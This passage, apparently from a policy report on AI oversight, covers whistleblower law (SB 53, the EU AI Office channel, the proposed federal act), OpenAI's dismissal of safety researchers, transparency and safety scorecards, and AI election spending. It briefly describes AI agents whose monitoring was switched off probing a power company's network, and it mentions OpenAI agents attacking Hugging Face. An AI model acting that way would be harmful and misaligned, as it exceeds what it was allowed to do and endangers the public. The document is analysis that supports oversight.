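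Embedding evaluators in a company also reduces the risk of leaks, because evaluators who work on the company's own hardware do not need to take its secrets away. Six evaluators add little to the risk of leaks that a developer already accepts from its own employees. That risk justifies background checks, secure rooms and penalties for disclosure, but it does not justify refusing to show a regulator a safety finding.

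Expertise is the hardest shortage to fix, because so many specialists have ties to a developer. Barring anyone with a past connection would leave too few evaluators, but loose rules would allow conflicts of interest like Andersen's. A workable compromise would let former employees evaluate other developers at once but make them wait, perhaps two years, before evaluating their old company or taking a job at one they have evaluated. A levy could pay them salaries closer to the industry's. Public bodies could also reserve scarce specialists for examining models and have ordinary investigators check dates and approvals and look for missing records, which requires much less knowledge of AI.

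## Protecting employees who report problems

Boards, regulators and evaluators mostly see what a developer shows them, while its engineers see how the models behave every day. An engineer can tell a director that a summary left out a bad result, or tell an attorney general that a published claim is false. Employees who are willing to report also make penalties more effective. Even a large fine deters little when a breach is unlikely to be discovered, and one employee who knows about the breach and feels safe reporting it can make discovery far more likely.

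### From the manager to the press

Suppose an engineer at a large Californian developer finds that a team has switched off the monitoring on a group of AI agents, and that the agents have started probing an electricity company's network. She tells her manager first. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bars developers from punishing certain safety staff for telling a superior about a breach of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. Her report can turn out to be wrong, provided she had reasonable cause to believe it. A manager with a launch date to meet can still discourage her in ways that are hard to prove, such as giving her a poor review or moving her to another project.

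Her next option is the anonymous internal channel that SB 53 requires large developers to provide, with monthly updates on any investigation. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the company can probably work out who sent a report, and that the act does not explicitly forbid it from trying. Safety staff may use the channel if they act in good faith, but the act protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause. A sincere engineer with weak evidence could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under the act if the company fired her.

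The company must share these reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except anyone accused in them. A report that just misses one update could wait three months, which is long enough for the company to release the model. Going straight to the board is faster but can be risky. Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner said the company's human resources department officially warned him for sending directors a memo about weak security. As Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner also said OpenAI later cited the memo as the reason it fired him instead of warning him again. The main official reason for firing him was that he had shared a different document with outside researchers. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

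If the board does nothing, the engineer can go to California's attorney general or a federal authority, and SB 53 forbids contracts that would stop her. The attorney general's office must keep a hotline caller's identity confidential during its initial review, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. Afterwards, the office may pass her report to the governor, legislators or federal agencies. LawAI is more concerned that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger involves no violation of the law.

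SB 53 does not explicitly protect an employee who goes to the press, even when the danger is imminent. Confidentiality terms have the most force against employees considering this step, especially if their shares depend on compliance. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after media coverage and that the law had offered him little protection.

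Equity can discourage an employee from speaking up at any stage of reporting a problem. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. That is roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year in equity that an engineer may be unable to sell for some time. Courts have not settled whether an employee who wins a retaliation case can recover shares that had not yet vested.

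Many engineers also work in the United States on employer-sponsored visas. A dismissed worker on an H-1B visa, the most common kind, usually has at most 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country, and a retaliation case takes much longer than that.

### Who qualifies under SB 53

An early draft of SB 53 protected employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers. The San Francisco Public Press reports that amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 narrowed the protection to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The legislature's analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes meant to address opponents' concerns. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, said that companies feared insiders would reveal proprietary information. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener,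 said he could not recall the details of the late changes.

The act covers a reasonable belief that a catastrophe could happen, so the San Francisco Public Press goes too far in classing it as offering no protection before harm occurs. The difficulty is the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A danger likely to kill 40 people would not qualify, and an engineer can rarely estimate the toll of something that has never happened.

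The effect of the narrower definition is clearest if the agents' probing broke no law and the developer had made no promise about monitoring them. The engineer works on the incident response team and reasonably believes that the agents, without human direction, could cut power to hospitals and kill more than 50 people. SB 53 protects her if she tells the attorney general.

A colleague who sells the company's models to utilities sees the same logs and makes the same report. He has no responsibility for safety incidents, so SB 53's protection for reports of danger does not cover him. California's general whistleblower law protects every employee, but only for reporting a breach of the law. If the developer had falsely told the public that it monitored all its agents, the general law would protect him for reporting the false statement. A contractor doing the same job as the engineer would not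 be protected for either report, unless a court decided that the contractor was really an employee. New York's general law would probably protect all three if they worked there, because it covers contractors and reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

Courts have not yet decided which employees SB 53's definition covers. LawAI notes that it could cover only the few people who handle catastrophic risks, or anyone who works on information security, since the theft of a model can count as a critical safety incident. An employee has to guess which reading a judge will choose before deciding whether to report.

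The state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, which a company at the act's revenue threshold earns in under eleven minutes. A lawsuit is a more serious deterrent. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the dismissal would make her colleagues afraid to speak up.

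### European and federal alternatives

The EU's AI Office opened a reporting channel in November 2025 for breaches of the AI Act by developers of general-purpose models. People can send documents anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Gitau and colleagues, two of whom advised the office, call the channel the world's first AI-specific whistleblowing channel. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the act.

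Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and the Senate sent it to committee. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons filed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. It was still a proposal when Sayidali and colleagues assessed it that August. The draft Great American AI Act also has a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026).

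| | SB 53 and California's general law | EU directive and AI Office channel | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Certain safety staff for dangers, any employee for breaches of law | Anyone who learned of the breach through work, including contractors, and relatives at risk of retaliation | Current and former employees, independent contractors |
| What they can report | Catastrophic danger or a breach of law | A breach of the AI Act | A breach of federal law, or a substantial and specific danger |
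| Who can receive it | Superiors, colleagues who can investigate, public authorities | The company, national authorities, the AI Office | Superiors, regulators, law enforcement, Congress |
| Going to the press | No explicit protection | Protection if other channels fail or danger is imminent | No explicit protection |
| Status | In force | In force | Proposed, as of August 2026 |

The European rules protect the most people but do little for an engineer in San Francisco. She can send a report to the AI Office, but an American court would be unlikely to apply the directive if her employer dismissed her. SB 53's list of recipients for protected reports does not include foreign regulators either. Since the biggest developers employ most of their staff in the United States, the best-informed employees may be the least likely to report to the AI Office.

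The federal bill would protect a salesman as well as an engineer, because it applies regardless of job title and does not require a catastrophe. But it has a serious drafting flaw. It protects reports that a company failed "to appropriately respond" to a danger, so, as Gitau and colleagues explain, an employee might have to prove both the danger and the inadequate response. A developer that had held two meetings about the danger could argue that it had responded. Gitau and colleagues would delete the phrase, extend the bill to breaches of state AI laws, and add protection for employees' equity and immigration status.

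Neither the federal bill nor SB 53 protects outside evaluators from the developer they examine. METR's staff at Anthropic have contracts with METR, so they would have no retaliation claim under either if Anthropic ended their access after an unwelcome report. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

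On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, later named as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI first said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", in a statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). On 9 October OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not specify what the researchers had shared.

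The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he received no further details. The letter said Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models monitorable, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers feared the company's statements about them had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly.

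Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can have permission to talk to an evaluator and still break a rule about what to send. To judge the dispute, an outsider would need to see the rule, the messages and how OpenAI had treated other staff who did similar things. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could ask someone independent to examine all three and publish a conclusion without revealing the secrets.

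SB 53 might not help the researchers even if their account is correct. They may well count as safety staff under the act, but METR is not a public authority, a superior or a colleague, so messages to METR fall outside the act's list of protected disclosures. A developer that invites evaluators should therefore give its staff written rules on what they may share, and treat a good-faith conversation with an evaluator like a report to a manager.

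### Speaking together

Employees can reduce their personal risk by speaking as a group. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", objecting to broad confidentiality agreements and asking companies not to retaliate against critics. Six of them signed anonymously. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that OpenAI responded by pointing to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its safety committee.

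In 2025 former OpenAI employees and outside experts wrote a letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the company's restructuring, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. The attorneys general had the power to act, and they allowed a revised version with conditions. The letter was only one source of pressure on them.

The largest such letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026. In it, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A company can dismiss three researchers much more easily than hundreds, and OpenAI's staff showed their collective strength in 2023, when their threat to leave helped reinstate Sam Altman.

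Open letters work best for opinions about policy. They are a poor way to report a specific incident, such as a team switching off its monitoring, because only a few people know about it and publishing it could break the law or help an attacker. US labour law protects employees who act together over their pay and working conditions, but it may not cover a letter about AI's risks to the public.

### Secrets, security and a workable channel

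Developers have good reasons to restrict what employees share. A stolen model or a working method for bypassing its safeguards could do great harm, and a company that could never discipline employees for leaks would struggle to keep its models and such methods secure. Gandhi also worried that if too many people qualified for protection, more of them would use it unfairly.

These concerns are strongest for public disclosure and weakest for a confidential report to an official. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from public records requests, and federal trade secret law already gives immunity to people who reveal a secret to the government in confidence to report a suspected violation of the law. That immunity should also cover reports of serious dangers that break no law. An engineer can usually describe a danger without handing over the model's parameters or the code for an attack. Reporting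 rules can require her to leave those out unless an investigator with secure storage asks for them.

A workable channel would contain the following:

- Access for everyone who sees the evidence, including contractors and outside evaluators.
- Protection for a reasonable belief that a serious danger exists, without a minimum number of deaths.
- A recipient outside the management of the project, who passes urgent reports to a named director within three days.
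- A ban on trying to identify an anonymous reporter.
- Monthly updates, and a right to go to a regulator at any time.
- A right to go public if the company and the regulator fail to act or the danger is imminent, with an exception for classified information.
- No loss of vested equity for reporting or for refusing to sign a promise of silence, and temporary permission to stay in the country while a retaliation case continues.
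- An independent review before the company dismisses anyone who has reported a danger in the past 90 days.

The review would delay some justified dismissals, but during it the company could suspend a suspected leaker's access to its systems while keeping them on full pay. The regulator also needs technical staff who can tell an urgent report from a mistaken one. An employee who is unsure can already get advice before reporting. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that Koch founded, runs a service that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information.

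## How researchers, journalists and campaign groups use what is disclosed

Researchers, journalists and campaign groups use published documents, and occasionally leaks, to put pressure on developers. They score the documents, compare a company's promises with its conduct, publish the results, complain to authorities and, less often, go to court.

The Midas Project followed much of this sequence. It publicised OpenAI's missing risk tiers, and reporters got an answer from the company. It could not take the last step because SB 53 gives campaign groups no right to sue over such a breach.

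People who have suffered an injury can sue for themselves. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. Their complaint drew on a 2024 *Washington Post* report to allege that the company had squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

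Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI companies' openness since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third and latest edition, published in December 2025. The researchers asked 23 companies to report on their main model. Seven agreed, and the researchers wrote reports on six more companies from public sources.

The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its risks; and 36 cover its use and effects. Two team members scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then dispute a score or supply more information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

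| Company | 2024 score | 2025 score | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | Index team |
| Google | 47 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | 32 | Index team |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | Not scored | 26 | Index team |
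| Mistral | 55 | 18 | Index team |
| Midjourney | Not scored | 14 | Index team |
| xAI | Not scored | 14 | Index team |
| Average of all companies scored that year | 58 | 40.69 | |

Twelve of the thirteen companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four published tests of the risks when they released the model. Only IBM gave outsiders the code and prompts to repeat its risk tests. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies favour capability tests because good results attract customers, while risk results may help someone who later sues the company. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much higher than the rest, perhaps because business customers take on some of a model's risks and ask more questions.

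### How far transparency really fell

The fall from 58 to about 40 overstates the change, because the two averages cover different companies. The nine companies in both editions averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a fall of six points. Most of the remaining difference comes from the change in which companies the team scored, including the addition of four newcomers that averaged only 21.5.

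Even the six-point fall is not a like-for-like comparison, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The team wrote 55 new ones and adapted the other 36, often making them stricter. In 2024, for instance, a company could earn a point by loosely describing what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for.

Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Reports by companies score roughly twice as high as those by the team, partly because a company can disclose information that was not already public. Mistral's 37-point drop therefore reflects less cooperation and a different flagship model as well as greater secrecy.

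Individual disclosures are better evidence that companies are disclosing less. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but didn't name a supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data. Stanford HAI points out that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Meta also stopped listing the kinds of behaviour the model should avoid. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

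Transparency declined at several important companies, including Meta and OpenAI, but nobody can say by how many points. A legislator citing the index would be safer naming specific information that a company has stopped publishing than quoting the change in the average score.

### How one indicator produces a score

Indicator 50 covers which outside organisations tested a model before its release. In its answer for o3, published in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI named the US and UK government institutes. The document describing the company's tests also listed METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, but OpenAI received no point for this indicator.

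To earn the point, a company normally has to name the testers, explain the terms of their work, including whether the developer can control what they publish, and disclose any payments. OpenAI's answer didn't include the terms or any payments. The scorers did give OpenAI a point for the same information under indicator 51, which only requires a company to disclose the parties contracted to evaluate risks.

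A company can also earn the point for indicator 50 by stating that no outsider tested its model. OpenAI gave access to at least five organisations and scored zero, while a developer that gave access to nobody and admitted it would score one. This rule makes sense in an index of transparency, though not in one of safety, because the public learns something important from the admission.

A point also would not show that the tests were difficult enough, that the developer fixed the problems they revealed, or that its account was true. Every indicator counts equally, so disclosing how much water a training run used earns as many points as disclosing the level of risk that would stop a release. A company could score 100 even if it reported that its model had failed every safety test. Readers interested in safety are therefore better off looking up the few indicators that concern it and ignoring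 the total.

### Grading safety frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded what companies promise. Their organisation, the nonprofit SaferAI, assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Each criterion receives between 0% and 100%, and a firm "will" scores higher than "may consider". The assessors weighted criteria within each group by importance, but the four groups count equally:

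overall score = (identification + analysis + treatment + governance) ÷ 4

Anthropic scored about 34%, the average of 26, 21, 41 and 49, which was the highest of the twelve. OpenAI scored 33%, the Emirati company G42 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, xAI and Nvidia 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. A company that copied the best existing provision on each criterion would score 54%. Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding standard, so the low scores partly reflect how new the field is. The shortfall from 54% is harder to excuse, because at least one company has already adopted each provision needed to reach it.

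None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression. Most also did not provide for an executive responsible for risk. Several reserved the right to consider what competitors were doing, so one company could use another's lower standard as a reason to lower its own.

Comparing successive versions of a framework can reveal changes that a company has not advertised. An earlier Google DeepMind framework set one threshold at AI "substantially accelerating" research, for example by doubling its pace from 2020–2024 rates. The next version removed the number and the years. In 2025 xAI replaced a promise of outside safety testing with a statement that it "may" give outside testers unredacted publications. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, but it explained its reasons at length, so critics could dispute them.

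These scores measure what a framework contains, so they cannot show whether the promised process is any good or whether the company follows it. For example, xAI released its model Grok 4 without the test results it had promised in its framework.

### Studies of kept commitments

In 2023 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, covering matters such as outside testing and security. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues turned these commitments into a detailed scoring guide and applied it to the public behaviour of sixteen companies. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was only 52%.

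The companies scored lowest on protecting their models' parameters from theft, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the sixteen had published nothing about it by the end of 2024, so an outsider could not tell whether they had kept their word. They may have protected their models without disclosing it.

A year later, eight of the thirteen companies in the Transparency Index described how they protected their models from theft. Wan and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the index, because some companies published the information when the team asked for it. The two studies covered different companies and used different rules, so the gain is hard to measure. The index is still a useful example of a scorecard changing what a company discloses without a legal threat.

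### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, published its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July. The index assesses nine companies on 37 indicators. The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, from its handling of current harms to its plans for AI that could threaten human survival.

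The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades. Although OpenAI and Google DeepMind both got a C, OpenAI scored 2.28, which was 0.02 short of a C+, while Google DeepMind scored 2.01, barely enough for a C. No company did better than a D+ on existential safety, the area concerned with human survival.

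The experts also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if they approached a dangerous limit. The press brought that finding to a much larger audience. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented it as a sign that voluntary safety was weakening before governments had a lasting replacement.

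Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute published only the averages. Outsiders can therefore check the evidence but cannot reproduce a grade. SaferAI, by contrast, published its reasoning and supporting quotations for each of its 780 scores.

The table compares the companies that appear in all three scorecards.

| Company | Transparency Index: what it discloses | Framework study: what it promises | AI Safety Index: experts' overall judgement |
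|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 out of 100 | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 35 out of 100 | 33% | C |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 41 out of 100 | 20% | C |
| Meta | 31 out of 100 | 21% | D+ |
| xAI | 14 out of 100 | 16% | F |

Anthropic comes first and xAI last on all three, so those two positions are more credible than any single grade. Google's position depends on what is measured, since it discloses more than OpenAI but promises much less in its framework. Anthropic's best result is still a C+, and it meets only about a third of the framework standard, so customers and legislators should not treat first place as a certificate of safety.

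### What scholars need beyond documents

Documents cannot show how a model will answer a question that nobody has asked. Researchers also need access to the models, legal protection while they test them, and data on how other people use them.

Five of the thirteen companies in the Transparency Index released their main model's parameters, so anyone with enough computing power could test those models. To test the others, researchers generally need an account and money. In mid-2025 OpenAI offered researchers up to $1,000 each in credits. It reviewed applications every three months, so it might release a new model before an applicant got a reply. Credits on this scale suit studies of chatbots better than studies of agents. If an answer cost 10 cents, $1,000 would buy 10,000 answers, enough to run a 500-question test twenty times. If a long task for an AI agent cost $20, the same credits would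 buy only 50 attempts.

OpenAI earned no point for this programme because it did not publish its criteria for choosing researchers or a deadline for its decisions. A company with unpublished criteria could quietly turn down its critics. A university consortium or a public agency could solve that problem by awarding the credits, which the company would still pay for.

In 2024, the researcher Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue people who test models in good faith. The proposal, which led to the open letter for a safe harbour, also asked companies not to suspend these testers' accounts, or at least to give them an independent appeal. Protecting accounts matters because a company can end a study in seconds by closing one, without going to court.

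In mid-2025, OpenAI paid between $200 and $20,000 for reports of security flaws and promised not to take legal action against people who followed its programme's rules. But the programme excluded jailbreaks and false answers, which are among the things safety researchers most want to study. The Transparency Index gave OpenAI the point for having a policy but noted that the protection for such research was unclear. Meta's rewards go further in one respect, covering some catastrophic risks.

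Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2025 that researchers use a standard form to report flaws, and that a central body pass each report to every developer it might affect. The same jailbreak often works on several companies' models, so telling only one company leaves the others exposed.

On average, companies satisfied a quarter of the Transparency Index's indicators on usage data, and none gave detailed figures for how much people used its main model. Anthropic has been the most open, publishing an analysis of a million conversations and studies of the work people do with its models. These are valuable, but Anthropic chose the categories, and outsiders cannot check the underlying conversations.

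One possible solution comes from the European Union's Digital Services Act, which lets researchers request data from very large online platforms to study risks to society. A national authority, rather than the company, vets the researchers. A similar right for AI would need strong privacy rules because people tell chatbots about their health, money and relationships. Researchers could work in secure rooms and take out only totals, as they do with confidential census records.

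### The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan for its nonprofit to give up control of the business. Early in 2025 EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California charities, unions and community groups, began pressing the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect the nonprofit's assets. The San Francisco Foundation, a grant-making charity, helped lead the coalition, which grew to more than 60 organisations.

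The former OpenAI employees and outside experts who wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware that April called themselves Not For Private Gain. The name came from OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, which states that the organisation does not exist for anyone's private gain. The certificate was public, so anyone could compare it with the plan, and the campaigners needed neither access to a model nor technical expertise to argue that the two conflicted.

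On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would stay in control. The company said it had decided this after "hearing from civic leaders" and talking to the two attorneys general, who conditionally approved the revised plan in October.

Few campaigns against an AI company have a result this easy to trace, because the demand, the change of plan and the company's explanation are all public and dated. But nobody can separate the campaigners' influence from that of the attorneys general, who had their own legal duties, or Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI over the same issue. The campaigners also got only part of what they wanted, since EyesOnOpenAI had asked for the charity's assets to go to a genuinely independent body.

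The campaign worked partly because it reached officials who already had power over OpenAI as a charity. Campaigners who objected to a similar decision at Meta or xAI would have no comparable official to petition. A campaign group should therefore find out who can legally stop a decision before spending money on publicity.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

While the restructuring was under review, OpenAI used its defence against Musk's lawsuit to demand documents from its critics. NBC News reported in October 2025 that at least seven nonprofits, including Encode, the Midas Project and the San Francisco Foundation, had received subpoenas.

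Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena to his home while he and his wife were having dinner. The subpoena covered his private messages about SB 53, a California bill that Encode was then supporting. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said OpenAI had asked his group for a list of the journalists, congressional offices, former employees and others it had talked to about the restructuring. He also said insurers had since refused to cover the group because of the dispute.

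Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the restructuring, and OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk, who owns the rival company xAI, was funding or coordinating its critics. Encode and the Midas Project both said he did not fund them, and the Midas Project had also criticised xAI.

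OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask whether Musk was funding campaign groups, because a competitor that secretly paid for a public-interest campaign would be misleading the public and the court. But OpenAI could have limited its request to records of payments from Musk and communications with him. Messages with legislators about a safety bill had little obvious connection to his funding, and lists of journalists and former employees could expose confidential sources. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the company's conduct did not seem great and that saying so might put his career at risk.

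Whatever OpenAI intended, a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can send many subpoenas at little cost, while a nonprofit with a handful of staff has to hire a lawyer to answer one. The nonprofit can ask a judge to cancel or narrow the subpoena, but that also costs money. Courts could require a company to get a judge's approval before it demands a critic's communications with legislators, journalists or whistleblowers. The company could still obtain evidence of a rival's funding, and small groups would face fewer demands unrelated to the case.

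### Funding, errors and the lack of a mandate

Critics of companies have interests of their own. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the AI Safety Index, also runs a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. One of the index's seven graders, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which one of the graded companies had subpoenaed. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which it ranked third. Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation has funded many AI safety groups, was an early investor in Anthropic. The San Francisco Foundation and some of its partners give or receive charitable grants, so they might have benefited if OpenAI's charity had given its assets away.

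None of this shows that the findings are wrong. SaferAI disclosed its work for G42, and anyone can check its scores against the published framework. Wan and colleagues list their own connections in detail. For example, Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, but the team says it had already settled the scores and that a colleague reviewed his work. The AI industry also spends heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, began in 2025 with more than $100 million. Excluding every critic with an interest would leave few people with the money or expertise to criticise developers.

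Scorecards also contain mistakes. The Transparency Index paper gives Meta a score of 31 in most places but 28 in one, and Anthropic 46 in most places but 43 in one. The published average of the thirteen scores, 40.69, matches only the higher figures. During scoring, companies corrected, clarified or added information on about nineteen indicators each. For each company it examined, the team's AI agent found relevant public information on eight to seventeen indicators that the human researchers had missed. So an outsider who reports that a company has disclosed nothing may not have found the right page.

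The best protection is to show the company the findings before publication, give it a fixed time to reply and publish the evidence for each score. The company should be able to correct facts but not delay or veto the result. Wan and colleagues gave companies a week for their first response, and many then exchanged emails or met with the team. A shorter deadline may be reasonable for a journalist reporting an urgent danger.

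One objection is that campaign groups try to influence decisions that affect everyone, although the public did not elect them and cannot vote them out. They may also care about different risks from the people they claim to speak for. Campaigners can reply that they cannot impose anything. In the OpenAI case, elected or publicly appointed officials decided what to accept, and the company could put its own arguments to those officials.

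That reply is persuasive as long as the officials listen to more than one side. A well-funded group can still crowd out people with less money, such as workers whose jobs are at risk or residents near a data centre. An agency that consults outside groups should publish whom it met, ask those groups to name their main donors, and pay the expenses of groups that could not otherwise attend. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted rival groups to be able to take a favoured group's place, and these rules would make that easier.

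## Guarding against a captured or abusive government

A government can fail as a check on developers in two ways. Developers and campaign groups both lobby officials, but developers can spend far more, and they may gain so much influence that the state stops restraining them. The state's leaders may also use their power over companies for their own ends, such as punishing critics or spying on citizens. Preventing one failure can make the other more likely, since a president could abuse an agency strong enough to stand up to the industry.

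### Election money from both camps

AI companies and their investors mostly spend on US elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a tracker's count of $79 million spent across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. The money came from two rival networks, Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future, backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

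More than a quarter of the total went to one race, a Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores's supporters outspent his opponents by nearly two to one, so the result does not show that the industry's money beat him.

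It also doesn't show that the money was wasted. According to Gadget Review's *AI Is Buying the 2026 Midterms*, Molly White, the writer who runs the tracker, thinks such spending is mainly meant to warn other politicians against opposing the industry. A warning that works is hard to detect, because the legislator never introduces a bill. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing how many AI bills legislators in safe and vulnerable seats sponsor before and after a campaign like the one against Bores.

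The networks' success rates are even less informative. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that by late October only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats. A donor who backs a near-certain winner does not change who holds the seat, but may gain a grateful legislator. In the most expensive contested race, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, but she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

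Leading the Future supported the final RAISE Act after New York's governor had persuaded legislators to weaken its reporting rules and penalties, according to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The network still opposed Bores, largely because he had pushed for the stronger version. The governor's changes made the act acceptable to the network, but they also brought the act closer to California's, so she may have wanted them anyway.

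Voters cannot always find out who is paying. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises Sledge's finding that the Leading the Future network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules. White's publication, Citation Needed, points out that Public First Action, a nonprofit in the opposing Public First network, does not have to name its donors. The online tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* puts the nonprofit's money from undisclosed sources at $30 million.

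Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026, according to WYSU (2026). Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections. That condition has limited effect, because a group that pays for its lobbying with Anthropic's money can spend more of its other donations on candidates.

The table compares these sums with other political spending. The lobbying figure comes from Gadget Review, which credits it to the campaign group Issue One but does not give the period it covers. The Brennan Center reports the inauguration gifts, and the figure for Meta comes from the online tracker.

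| Money | Amount | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI super PACs' spending on the 2026 congressional elections | $79 million | Which candidates each network wanted | Whether it changed a result or a later vote |
| Direct lobbying by OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia | $50.9 million | What the companies pay to reach officials | How much of it concerned AI, and what officials would have done anyway |
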